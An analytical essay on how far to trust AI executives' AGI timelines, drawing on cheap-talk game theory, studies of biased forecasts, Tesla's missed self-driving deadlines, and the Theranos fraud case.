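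What an interested party says can still be informative even when the listener cannot verify it, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, an adviser knows something that a listener does not, and the two want somewhat different decisions. In the version usually taught, the adviser knows a number *t* between 0 and 1, and the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing the adviser, she chooses an action *y*. She wants *y* to equal *t*, and he wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal.

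For AI, *t* could stand for how near AGI is, with 1 meaning very near, and *y* for how much an investor puts in. The investor wants her investment to match *t*. The founder also thinks she should invest more when AGI is nearer, but at every value of *t* he wants her to invest a bit more than she would choose to.

Complete honesty would not last. If the investor took exact reports at face value, the founder would report *t* + *b* and get the investment he wanted. She would realize this and stop believing him. But she can still believe him if he says something less precise.

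Suppose the founder says "far" when *t* is below some cutoff *c* and "near" when it is above. An investor who hears "far" knows that *t* lies between 0 and *c*, so she invests the midpoint, *c*/2. If she hears "near", she invests (1 + *c*)/2. The founder has no reason to lie only if he is indifferent between the two messages when *t* equals *c*. His ideal investment at that point, *c* + *b*, must therefore be halfway between her two possible investments, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

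With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the investor puts in 0.15 if the founder says "far" and 0.65 if he says "near". A founder who knows that *t* is 0.3 wants the investor to put in 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both amounts. If *t* is lower, he prefers to say "far", and if it is higher, he prefers "near". He tells the truth in both cases, although he is biased and would face no penalty for lying.

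The speaker's bias, *b*, limits how much detail he can credibly give. For his messages to be believable, each must cover an interval 4*b* longer than the one below it, and all the intervals must fit between 0 and 1. *N* different messages are therefore possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. When *b* is 0.1, this expression equals 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so he can send only two. A third message would require *b* to be below 1/12. If *b* is 1/4 or more, even two messages are impossible and the investor learns nothing.

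Even two words help the investor a great deal. They cut the investor's average squared error by 63%, from about 0.083 before the founder speaks to about 0.031 afterwards. An unbiased adviser limited to two words would split the range in the middle and cut the error by 75%. In this example, then, most of the investor's remaining error comes from the limit of two words, and the bias makes it somewhat worse.

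"Far" is also more precise than "near", because it covers only 30% of the range while "near" covers 70%. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) finds a related pattern when lying carries a penalty, as it would for a founder who cares about his reputation. Speakers almost always exaggerate. Listeners can still infer low values from the claims, but speakers with values near the top cluster on the highest claims. If AI leaders behave like this, a listener can correct a moderate forecast for exaggeration, but she learns little from the difference between two very aggressive dates.

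### What the model assumes

The listener in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the exact size of the speaker's bias and can work out when he will use each message. Because she allows for this, he doesn't fool her on average, and his bias only makes her estimates less precise. Most people who read about AI have to guess both the bias and how it shapes what the speaker says. An investor who takes an inflated claim literally will invest too much, and a critic who overestimates the bias will throw away useful information.

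The model also has an outcome, which economists call babbling, in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker, knowing this, says nothing meaningful. It is possible however small the speaker's bias. Ignoring leaders' forecasts entirely is therefore partly self-fulfilling, because a leader has little reason to make a careful forecast if nobody will distinguish it from a careless one.

The assumption that matters most for AI is that how much investment the founder wants depends on the facts. He wants somewhat more than they justify, but he would want less if AGI were further away. Critics have in mind a speaker who wants as much money as possible whatever the facts. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of slides for graduate students at MIT, gives a simple case of this kind. If the listener has only two options and the speaker always wants the same one, cheap talk conveys nothing. Such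 a speaker is like the job applicant who says that he is a good worker.

Company leaders' interests probably overlap partly with those of their investors. More money is useful to a founder almost regardless of when AGI arrives, especially in the month before a funding round. But if he tells investors to expect AGI in two years and builds data centres to match, a ten-year wait could ruin him, and those investors will not trust him the next time. According to Wolitzky, a theme of this research is that such overlap is more common than one might think.

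Even a speaker who wants only a sale can sometimes be believed on some points. In another example from Wolitzky's slides, a seller has two goods, and a buyer will take at most one. If the seller truthfully says which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and he gains nothing by naming the wrong one. Similarly, an AI company's head might be credible about which abilities will come first, say programming before laboratory work, even if his dates are not. This works only if the seller does not care which good the buyer chooses. Wolitzky doubts that the result survives if the seller has even a slight preference, and a company that earns its money from programming tools has a stronger one.

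With several speakers, the listener can also compare their accounts. In theory, she can make them all honest by threatening to do something they would all hate if their reports disagree. Wolitzky calls one version of the assumption that she can do this "not necessarily realistic". It does not describe AI investors, who kept funding all the companies while their leaders' AGI forecasts differed by a decade.

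### Other reasons to trust a speaker

Interests are only one of five kinds of evidence that Goldman suggested a layperson could use when two experts disagree. The others are the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, ratings of the two by people qualified to judge them, and their track records. He treated interests as decisive in a rather narrow case. If the layperson has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the second, and no other reason to prefer either, she should trust the second more.

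The dispute over AGI does not fit that case well. The leaders have an obvious interest, but the academics on the other side have reputations to protect, and there is plenty of other evidence to consider. Goldman noticed that an expert's interests are often among the easiest facts for an outsider to learn, which may explain why they get so much attention in this debate. Anyone can see that Altman raises money, but judging whether his forecast is reasonable takes work.

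Goldman thought that an expert's past success might be the layperson's best evidence for judging that expert. Laypeople can use it because claims that only experts can assess today may become easy for anyone to check later. His example was a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Almost nobody in 2000 could have said whether it would happen, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it does. Anyone will be able to check AGI forecasts in the same way once their dates arrive, provided the forecaster has defined AGI clearly enough.

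An appeal to motive is a fallacy when someone uses it to show that a claim is false, or to avoid an argument they could check for themselves. Amodei's June 2026 forecast was conditional on scaling laws holding for another year or two. Listeners can use evidence to judge whether those laws have held so far and whether powerful AI would follow if they continued, and his shares in Anthropic don't affect the answers. If he says instead that AGI is near because of what he has seen inside the company, listeners have only his word for it, and it is reasonable to ask what he gains by saying so.

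Most real forecasts rest partly on an argument that outsiders can follow and partly on trust that the speaker has reported all the relevant evidence. An outsider may understand the argument but not be able to tell whether the speaker has left out experiments that went badly. The speaker's interest is then a good reason to look for the missing evidence and ask what critics would add, but not a reason to skip the argument.

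### Exaggeration, over-optimism and self-selection

Deliberate exaggeration, sincere over-optimism and self-selection can all make the leaders' dates too early, but each calls for a different correction from the listener.

If a leader exaggerates on purpose, adding a fixed number of years to his forecast won't recover what he believes, because he may exaggerate more to some audiences than to others. A listener should give more weight to what he says when he has little to gain or when a false statement would hurt him, and should treat his sales pitches as almost no evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. What he tells colleagues in private is better evidence still, if the listener can find it out.

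Sincere over-optimism is easier to correct. The leader still bases his date on evidence, so the listener can adjust it by the usual size of his error. If developments forecast by people like him have typically taken twice as long as predicted, she can read "three years" as six. Proof of his sincerity doesn't help her make this correction, since an over-optimist will stake his savings and career on a date that is far too early.

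Self-selection can mislead a listener. Suppose 100 of 1,000 equally well-informed researchers expect AGI within five years, and five of those 100 start AI companies. All five founders will predict AGI within five years, and a listener who hears only from them will think informed people are unanimous, when 90% disagree. Asking the other 995 would correct this. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a rough attempt to do so, and its industry members did not, as a group, expect faster progress than its economists.

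This correction has limits. Selection explains why a founder expected AGI soon when he started his company, but not why he later changes his mind. Hassabis moved from five to ten years in December 2025 to two to three years in October 2026, long after he had founded DeepMind. Selection can also favour people who are right. Those who bet early on ever larger models now run some of the world's most valuable companies, while people who bet on methods that failed mostly do not. That could be good judgement or luck, but a listener who averages the founders' forecasts with everybody else's treats it entirely as luck.

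Applying all three corrections in full would count some of the error more than once. If the developments leaders forecast in the past took twice as long as promised, that factor of two already includes the effects of whatever lying, wishful thinking and selection went into the forecasts. A listener who doubles a new timeline and then halves her confidence in it because the speaker is raising money has probably discounted for the fundraising motive twice.

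### How large the bias is in other fields

Medical research provides one of the clearest comparisons between people with and without a financial interest. Goldman cited a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organizations and 5% of those funded by drug companies.

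A rough calculation converts this gap into a likelihood ratio. Suppose both groups tested equally good drugs and the non-profit studies were always right. Out of 100 drugs, 62 would be good and 38 bad. The companies fail only five, and if all five are bad, they pass 100% of the good drugs and 33 of the 38 bad ones, or 87%. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.15. Learning that a company's study was not unfavourable would raise the chance that the drug is good only from 62% to 65%, so the result should be discounted almost entirely. An unfavourable result from a company would show that the drug is bad, since under these assumptions companies fail only bad drugs.

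The true ratio may well be higher, because companies may mostly sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising. Some of the gap would then come from selection, and the sponsored results would deserve more trust. The comparison with AGI is closest on financial interest, since drug companies and AI companies both earn money when outsiders accept their conclusions. But a drug study reports results that already exist, and other researchers can repeat it. An AGI forecaster has much more freedom, so financial interest could bias the forecast more.

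Studies of founders are more relevant to AI company leaders. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) analyzed data from 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. The owners were more optimistic than the researchers had predicted, since known business survival rates had led them to expect only cautious optimism. The figure usually quoted from the paper, for instance in *The Effect of Overconfidence and Underconfidence on Entrepreneurial Intent* (Bakels, 2023), is that 81% put their own chances of success at about 70% or better. The owners also thought they were more likely to succeed than similar businesses, which cannot be true of most of them.

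These owners had little reason to sell anything to academics and had already committed to their businesses, so their answers suggest sincere over-optimism or self-selection rather than deliberate hype. This weakens the defense that AI leaders obviously believe their forecasts, since these owners presumably believed theirs too.

The comparison with AGI forecasts is otherwise limited. The owners were estimating whether their own business would succeed, whereas AGI could arrive by the predicted date even if the leader's company went bankrupt and a competitor built it. The owners also gave odds rather than dates, so their answers don't show how many years to add to a forecast.

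The leader of a publicly traded AI company is more like a manager forecasting their own company's earnings. Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken studied such forecasts in 2005 and found that managers were more willing to misrepresent what they knew when investors would have had trouble detecting it. Earnings forecasts are fairly easy to check because accounting rules define earnings and the results arrive within months. AGI has no agreed definition and the forecast dates are usually years away, so if the pattern carries over, AI company leaders have more room to shade their forecasts than an ordinary chief executive does. The pattern also suggests giving more weight to forecasts that name a specific ability and a near deadline.

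On the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, people collect money from the public to make a product and promise to deliver it by a certain month, so missed dates can be measured directly. In a 2014 study that drew on more than 48,500 Kickstarter projects, Ethan Mollick compared promised delivery dates with actual ones for funded design and technology projects. Over 75% delivered late, though the vast majority of founders did seem to keep their promises eventually. Projects that had raised more money tended to have longer delays.

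Kickstarter founders, like AI founders, give a date for something nobody has finished building while they ask for money. But Kickstarter founders usually know roughly how to make their product, and their delays often come from manufacturing rather than an unsolved scientific problem. AGI may need new ideas, which would make the delays longer. On the other hand, many Kickstarter founders have never shipped a product before, whereas the AI companies release new models every few weeks.

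A listener who used Mollick's figure anyway would give a leader's date about a one-in-four chance of being met. That is a severe discount for someone who had been taking the dates literally. But it would still mean a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 under Hassabis's latest forecast, while the expert panel's answers imply only about 20% by 2039.

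## The comparison with Elon Musk's self-driving promises

Musk's self-driving forecasts resemble AGI forecasts more than Kickstarter delivery dates do, because he was giving dates for something nobody yet knew how to build. He has also made these forecasts for more than a decade, so anyone can check how late he was and how his predicted dates changed.

"Self-driving" needs a definition as much as AGI does. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A Level 4 car can drive with nobody watching within set limits, such as one city or good weather, and a Level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. The Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in customers' Teslas is at Level 2, and Tesla now adds "Supervised" to the software's name.

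### What Musk promised

Musk made most of these promises in interviews, in his own posts and on Tesla's investor calls. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* traced the early ones, Fortune (2015) published one of the interviews, and CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) revisited the cross-country promises. Hudson Labs (2026), an investment-research company, scored 151 of his predictions about Tesla. Fortune (2025) covered his plans for robotaxis, or driverless taxis, as did Mathews (2025) in *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own*. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk’s self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30* compared those plans with the cars on the road. ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos*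 (2026) and Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* reported on Tesla's October 2026 investor call, the source of the newest date.

| Said | Promise | Promised for | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Full self-driving | June 2018 | Missed | Inverse |
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy | About end of 2017 | Missed | Fortune |
| Jan 2016 | Owners can summon a car from across the country, and it charges itself on the way | Jan 2018 | Missed | CleanTechnica |
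| 2016 | One coast-to-coast drive without human help, charging included | End of 2017 | Apparently done about eight years late, with people charging the car | CleanTechnica |
| Feb 2019 | The driver can sleep until the car arrives | End of 2020 | Missed | Hudson Labs |
| Apr 2019 | A million robotaxis | 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with about ten cars and a safety monitor in each | Hudson Labs |
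| July 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 | End of 2020 | Missed | Hudson Labs |
| Jan 2021 | More reliable than a human driver | End of 2021 | Missed | Hudson Labs |
| July 2023 | Better than a human driver | End of 2023 | Missed | Tesla investor call |
| Jan 2025 | Robotaxis in several cities | End of 2025 | Austin and the San Francisco area, with human monitors in both | Fortune; IBTimes UK |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed | Los Angeles Times |
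| July 2025 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, in some areas | End of 2025 | Missed | Clubic |
| July 2025 | Owners can add their cars to the robotaxi network | 2026 | Had not happened by mid-November 2026 | Mathews |
| Oct 2025 | 500 or more robotaxis around Austin | End of 2025 | About 30 | Los Angeles Times; IBTimes UK |
| Oct 2026 | First customers' cars drive unsupervised, within the robotaxi network | Second quarter of 2027 | Pending | ABC Color; Clubic |

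Musk was late with most things, but he was much later with autonomy. Hudson Labs lists predictions he made from February 2019 to January 2022, including 33 with a clear result on subjects other than autonomy, such as factories, deliveries and batteries. Seven of those 33 came true on time. Hudson Labs marks strictly. It counts Tesla's 499,550 deliveries in 2020 as a miss because Musk had said the company would comfortably exceed 500,000. Many of the other misses were also modest. For example, Tesla held a battery event about six months late and delivered its Cybertruck pickup about two years late.

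Eleven more predictions from those years concern self-driving or robotaxis. The one that came true was that Tesla would release a test version of FSD to a limited group on a particular day in October 2020. The other ten required a car that could drive without a person, and Tesla had no such car in service until years after the deadlines.

Musk missed his self-driving targets both when he sounded certain and when he hedged. In February 2019 he said of that year's target, "That is not a question mark." When he gave another date in July 2023, he admitted that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again. A CleanTechnica reader asked how many years to add when Musk says "fairly confident" and how many when he says "quite confident". It is reasonable to ask the same about Brockman's "extremely clear".

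### What Tesla's cars do without supervision

Tesla gave its first rides without a safety monitor in the car in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). By late November it was running robotaxis without in-car monitors in parts of eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, but it still kept a driver in every car in the San Francisco area.

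The service grew slowly at first, then quickly. The Los Angeles Times counted 59 vehicles in June 2026, all of them in Texas. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reported that by November 17 Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless use in that state, compared with 1,321 for its rival Waymo, though registered cars aren't necessarily carrying passengers. According to Clubic, in October the robotaxis drove mostly at low speeds and avoided motorways. Tesla's staff can also operate them remotely, and the Los Angeles Times reported two low-speed crashes while staff were doing so.

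Ordinary customers' cars still need an attentive driver. Tesla has since told some owners who paid for FSD years ago that their cars' computers will never run the unsupervised version. On November 16, Musk wrote that trials with owners' cars "may" start the following month, according to IBTimes UK's *'Coming Soon'* (2026). Tesla has also invited selected customers to buy its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. It will drive itself only where Tesla's robotaxis already run, according to Reuters' *Tesla invites select customers to buy Cybercab robotaxi for personal use* (2026).

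### How fast the date slid

A sliding date moves later as time passes, so the event stays about equally far off. One can measure the slide by plotting the date of each statement on the horizontal axis and the date it promised on the vertical axis, then fitting a straight line. The line has a slope of 0 if the forecaster sticks to one date, and a slope of 1 if he says "two years from now" every year, because his date then moves a year later with each year that passes.

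Eight of Musk's and Tesla's promises are similar enough to use, since each is about a car that drives without anyone supervising it. In decimal years, with the end of 2020 written as 2021.0, they are:

| Said (*s*) | Promised for (*p*) | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2015.4 | 2018.4 | 3.0 |
| 2016.0 | 2018.0 | 2.0 |
| 2019.1 | 2021.0 | 1.9 |
| 2020.5 | 2021.0 | 0.5 |
| 2021.1 | 2022.0 | 0.9 |
| 2023.5 | 2024.0 | 0.5 |
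| 2025.6 | 2026.0 | 0.4 |
| 2026.8 | 2027.5 | 0.7 |

The average of *s* is 2021.0 and the average of *p* is 2022.24. For the slope, multiply (*s* − 2021.0) by (*p* − 2022.24) in each row, add up the results, and divide by the sum of (*s* − 2021.0)²:

slope = 97.9 / 121.3 ≈ 0.81

So for every year that passed, the promised date slipped by almost ten months. The last row comes from Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI. Without it, the slope is 0.76, or about nine months per year.

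Between July 2020 and July 2025 the slope was 0.98, which means that the event came almost no closer in five years. The overall slope is lower because the early forecasts in the table were for two or three years ahead and the later ones for less than a year ahead. This shrinking gap is not reliable evidence of progress. A line fitted to the first five rows in 2021 would have projected that the gap would reach zero in spring 2023. The current fitted line projects spring 2027, close to Tesla's current target.

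The slope also doesn't measure how much the promise shrank. In 2015 Musk forecast complete autonomy. By July 2025 he was promising unsupervised driving in certain areas. Clubic noted that the October 2026 version was narrower still, since an owner's car will drive itself only as part of Tesla's network and only in the districts that network serves. AI company leaders could similarly keep their predicted date for AGI but weaken their definition of it.

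A forecaster with a slope close to 1 says "this year" whether or not the event will happen that year, so his statement is barely evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). A forecaster's slope can change. Musk's million robotaxis were supposed to include customers' own cars, and his date for adding those cars slipped six years between April 2019 and January 2025, a slope slightly above 1. Over the next 21 months, to October 2026, it slipped only about half a year, a slope of about 0.3. Each slope rests on just two statements, but the slippage slowed in the period when Tesla's driverless service started, so anyone tracking his dates would have had some reason to take the newer ones more seriously.

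### What Tesla gained, and whether Musk believed it

Tesla sold FSD for years before any of its cars could drive without supervision, and some customers paid more than $10,000 for it, according to Jalopnik. In the third quarter of 2026, more than 75% of the new cars Tesla delivered in North America came with FSD, according to a company report quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab gets a for sale date at last* (2026). Many of those buyers probably wanted the supervised version, which has improved a lot, so FSD sales don't show how many people believed the promises.

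Tesla's share price is better evidence. The shares rose more than 3% in after-hours trading in April 2024 when Musk announced a date for unveiling a robotaxi, as TRT World's *Elon Musk announces Tesla will unveil its Robotaxi this year* reported. In July 2026 he and his executives sounded more cautious about the rollout, and the shares fell 13% the next day. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, the robotaxi update probably contributed, though investors were also reacting to the quarter's other results. Tesla was trading at more than 166 times its expected earnings. Reuters' *Tesla tempers expectations for its robotaxi rollout* (2026) reported that robotaxis underpinned its market value of over $1 trillion and Musk's proposed pay package. Nobody has shown an equally direct link between predicted AGI dates and the valuations of AI companies.

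Tesla's history also weakens the argument that founders can be trusted because investors will stop believing those who mislead them. Musk had been missing his own deadlines for about a decade when Tesla's market value reached new highs, and the Los Angeles Times attributed the rise almost entirely to his promises about self-driving cars and robots. If AI investors are as forgiving, AI leaders' fear for their reputations will do little to stop them from exaggerating.

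It is harder to tell whether Musk believed his dates. CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* argued that he did, against the common view that he lied to raise the share price. Some of Tesla's decisions are consistent with his being sincere. From 2016 it built its cars with hardware it said was enough for full self-driving, and it now makes a car that is useless unless the software works. Fortune (2024) noted that Musk has also admitted to being optimistic about timelines.

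The October 2025 promise is the hardest to defend. With about ten weeks left in the year, Musk said Tesla would have 500 or more robotaxis around Austin by year's end, when about 30 were operating. He could have asked his own staff how many cars would be ready, and didn't have to guess when anyone would solve a scientific problem. His forecasts about the technology itself are suspicious for another reason. A sincere optimist who misses a three-year forecast should learn to allow more time, yet in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2025 Musk promised that the cars would be ready by the end of the same year. He may have seen real progress each time and thought the rest would be easy. Only Tesla's internal forecasts could settle whether he was sincere, by showing whether its engineers gave him the same dates.

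### Other carmakers and Waymo

Nissan, Ford and General Motors also missed their self-driving dates, so Musk's personality is a less obvious explanation for his own misses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who publishes a yearly scorecard of technology predictions, collected dates from across the car industry. Nissan aimed to sell autonomous cars by 2020, Ford planned a ride-hailing fleet without steering wheels or pedals by 2021, and General Motors intended to launch a robotaxi service through its subsidiary Cruise in 2019. A Cruise car struck and injured a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors eventually closed the business.

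These companies also gained from sounding advanced, so their record doesn't show whether their predictions were hype or honest mistakes. It does show that leaders with very different temperaments and company finances all underestimated the same problem.

Google's self-driving project was also late, but it succeeded. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, about eight years after Brin spoke. By September 2026 it was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). TechRadar reported that month that Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles with no driver, compared with one million for Tesla's (*Tesla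 Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*).

### How much carries over to AGI

Musk's self-driving record is direct evidence of how reliable his own AGI forecasts are. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not make his promises, so for them a fairer comparison is the record of the whole self-driving industry, which includes Waymo as well as Tesla.

A defender of the AI leaders could answer that self-driving cars are a special case because a mistake can kill someone. Musk described this difficulty in 2017, when he said that nobody would be comfortable sleeping in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. A robotaxi company has to handle nearly all the rare cases before it can remove the driver. An AI model that often fails can still be useful enough to sell, since a programmer can reject bad code.

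This explains some of the delay in self-driving, but not all of it. The coast-to-coast drive required only one car to succeed once, not a service safe enough for the public, and it still came about eight years late. Regulators were not the main problem either. In 2015 Musk expected the technology to be ready first and approval to take another year, or five or more years in some places. In October 2026 Elluswamy said the main obstacles were still technical.

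The defence also depends on what a leader means by AGI. Brockman's jagged AGI may be poor at some easy tasks, so it could arrive without anyone solving the rare cases. Hassabis and the expert panel set a standard closer to the one for driverless cars, because a system that handles most of a job but fails unpredictably at the rest would not meet it. If the last few per cent take as long for office work as they did for driving, the leaders with the strictest definitions should expect the longest delays.

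Self-driving forecasts give a rough idea of how many years to add. Brin predicted five years and it took eight, or 1.6 times as long. Musk predicted two years in December 2015 and it took about ten, or five times as long, counting to Tesla's first rides without a monitor. In October 2026, Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years. Multiplying that by 1.6 gives a date around 2030 or 2031, and multiplying it by five gives roughly 2037 to 2042. Both are earlier than the expert panel's median of 2050.

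Both factors probably understate the delay. They measure it only until a limited service began in a few places, while Musk had promised complete autonomy, which Tesla still doesn't have. They also come from a technology that did arrive. A technology that never arrives has no delay to measure, so a listener can't use these factors to rule out that AGI will never arrive.

The comparison does not support treating a missed date as a sign that the technology will never come. People were right to disbelieve Musk when he promised a million robotaxis in April 2019, but if they had also concluded that driverless taxis would never arrive, Waymo would have proved them wrong within 18 months.

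Seth Goldstein, an analyst at the investment-research firm Morningstar, made a better adjustment in October 2024. Musk had just said he expected to start robotaxi services in Texas and California the following year. Goldstein told Fortune that Tesla could manage a paid service "on a small scale" in 2025, but doubted it would be extensive. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with about ten cars.

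## The comparison with Theranos

People who compare AI company leaders with Musk accuse them of giving dates that are too early. A comparison with Theranos is a more serious charge, because its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, went to prison for lying to investors about what her blood-testing machine could do.

Gary Marcus made the comparison cautiously at first. In late 2024, he wrote that OpenAI usually reminded him of WeWork, the office-rental company, which had a charismatic founder, an immense valuation and a doubtful business plan. He had generally avoided mentioning Theranos because OpenAI kept releasing products that customers could try. Then he saw a graph from an OpenAI employee that gave him "major Theranos vibes". The graph had real dates on the horizontal axis but no label on the vertical axis, and its curve extended into the future. The step from GPT-4 to o1 was about three times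 as high as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although by most accounts the earlier improvement was much larger. Marcus thought someone had invented the curve and that viewers might mistake it for data, but he still leaned toward the WeWork comparison.

Marcus was blunter in 2025, after Altman published an essay saying that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. According to Wilkins's *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*, Marcus wrote that Altman kept making bigger promises that were harder to keep, and asked, "Did Elizabeth Holmes do the same?" He added a picture of Altman's head on a portrait of Holmes. Altman replied that OpenAI had hundreds of millions of happy users and the world's fifth-biggest website. Marcus said he would praise those achievements if Altman hadn't overstated what the technology could do "today and in the near future". Altman's user numbers are a reasonable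 response to the charge about today's technology, but they are very weak evidence of when superintelligence will arrive.

Readers of Marcus's newsletter disagreed about Theranos too. One called the comparison unfair because Theranos had committed fraud, while unrealistic expectations and bad reasoning are legal. Another said OpenAI's models had let them do useful work that was impossible before, and doubted that anyone could say the same of Theranos's machine. Someone else replied that selling expectations you know you can't meet is exactly what Theranos did. That reply assumes OpenAI's leaders know they can't deliver, but another reader, who had talked to people at such companies, thought those people believed in what they were building.

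### What Theranos told investors

Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. The company raised $945 million and reached a valuation of $9 billion, according to *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison* (Duffy and Gold, 2026). It built several devices but used only one of them, a small machine called the Edison, on patients' samples.

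The 2020 indictment of Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, appears in papers filed at the Supreme Court (2026). It accused them of telling investors that Theranos's analyzer was "presently capable" of feats it could not perform. Judge Nguyen (2025), in *USA v. Holmes*, described the trial evidence when the appeal court upheld both defendants' convictions. The two documents contrast the claims with what prosecutors alleged or witnesses described:

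| What investors heard | What prosecutors alleged or the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| The analyzer could run the full range of tests from a finger prick, faster and more accurately than ordinary methods | The Edison ran only 12 kinds of test and kept failing quality checks |
| Theranos tested patients' blood on its own machines | It ran many tests on other manufacturers' machines, some of them modified |
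| Revenue would pass $100 million in 2014 and reach about $1 billion in 2015 | The company reported about $1.9 million in total income for 2015 |
| Drug companies had validated the technology | They had not, and Holmes had put their logos on favourable reports herself |
| The US military had used the technology on the battlefield | It never had |
| The partnership with the pharmacy chain Walgreens was expanding | Walgreens was cutting back the number of stores |

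Secrecy made these claims hard to check. Theranos spent its first ten years in what Holmes called "stealth mode", with little public attention, and its shares never traded publicly. When important visitors gave blood, they watched a Theranos device that appeared to test it but was running a "null protocol", which tested nothing. Staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines. The indictment alleged that Holmes and Balwani also made false claims to journalists, then passed the resulting articles to investors as if they were independent confirmation.

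Some people who looked more closely had doubts. A Pfizer representative testified that Theranos had answered Pfizer's technical questions evasively, and Pfizer had no meaningful dealings with the company after 2008. Theranos's own laboratory staff warned Holmes and Balwani that the Edison was inaccurate, but they dismissed the warnings or blamed something else. Investors learned little of this until late 2015, when news reports revealed the problems and federal inspectors arrived unannounced. The inspectors found that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

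### The verdict and the case in 2026

In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and on three other counts, which covered about $144 million that particular investors had wired in 2014. The jurors could not agree on three counts about investors who had bought shares in late 2013. Prosecutors had dropped one count about patients, and the jury acquitted her of the rest, including conspiring to defraud patients.

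The jury convicted Holmes for what she told investors, and critics of AI leaders also worry about what those leaders tell investors. But the verdict does not show which of the many alleged lies the jurors believed she had told, so it is not evidence that any single claim, such as the revenue forecast, was enough to convict her.

Holmes's conviction still stood in late 2026. The appeal court had refused to rehear her case in May 2025 (ABC7 News, *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition to have fraud conviction appeal*, 2025). In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's separate appeal (Field, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*, 2026). A judge cut Holmes's sentence by a year in March 2026, to 10 years and three months, because sentencing guidelines had changed. She is due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 and finish her sentence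 in February 2030 (El Comercio, *Por qué Elizabeth Holmes, la estafadora del documental ‘You Can See Everything’*). She has also asked President Trump for an early release, and the request was still pending in September 2026 (The Daily Beast, *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Early Prison Release After Trump Plea*).

### Facts, forecasts and puffery

American law treats a false statement about the present differently from a forecast that turns out wrong. An AI company that says its model solves 98% of a set of problems is making a factual claim, and it commits fraud if it knows the figure is false and uses it to get investors' money. If its chief executive says he expects AGI by 2029, he is making a forecast, and being wrong is not fraud. If he says that AI will change everything, lawyers call that puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it.

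A forecast can still be dishonest, because the speaker implies that he believes it. For this reason, the indictment included Theranos's revenue projections, alleging that Holmes and Balwani predicted $1 billion while knowing that the company would take in very little. An AI leader who told investors to expect AGI in three years, while privately expecting it in twenty, would be doing something similar.

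Proving that in court is difficult. A 1995 law gives companies a "safe harbour" against investors' lawsuits over forecasts. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) describes how it protected Musk after he said in 2017 that Tesla would be able to build 5,000 cars a week. Factory staff had suggested to him that the goal was unreasonable. The court held that the safe harbour covers even ambitious goals that rest on assumptions about present facts, if the company adds meaningful warnings. It also held that disagreement inside the company didn't by itself remove the protection. The safe harbour doesn't apply to criminal cases like Holmes's or to statements made in a company's initial public offering.

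### The investors' suit over self-driving

Investors also sued Tesla and Musk over their statements about self-driving, but a federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), she found that most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false at the time. She also found that the investors had failed to show that Musk had the state of mind that fraud requires.

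Tesla's lawyers had argued that several of its statements about timelines and safety were puffery. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, pointed out that Tesla had won by persuading a judge that no reasonable investor would rely on some of what Musk said about self-driving. That comes close to discounting those statements entirely, although the argument applied to vague statements and did not depend on Musk having a financial interest.

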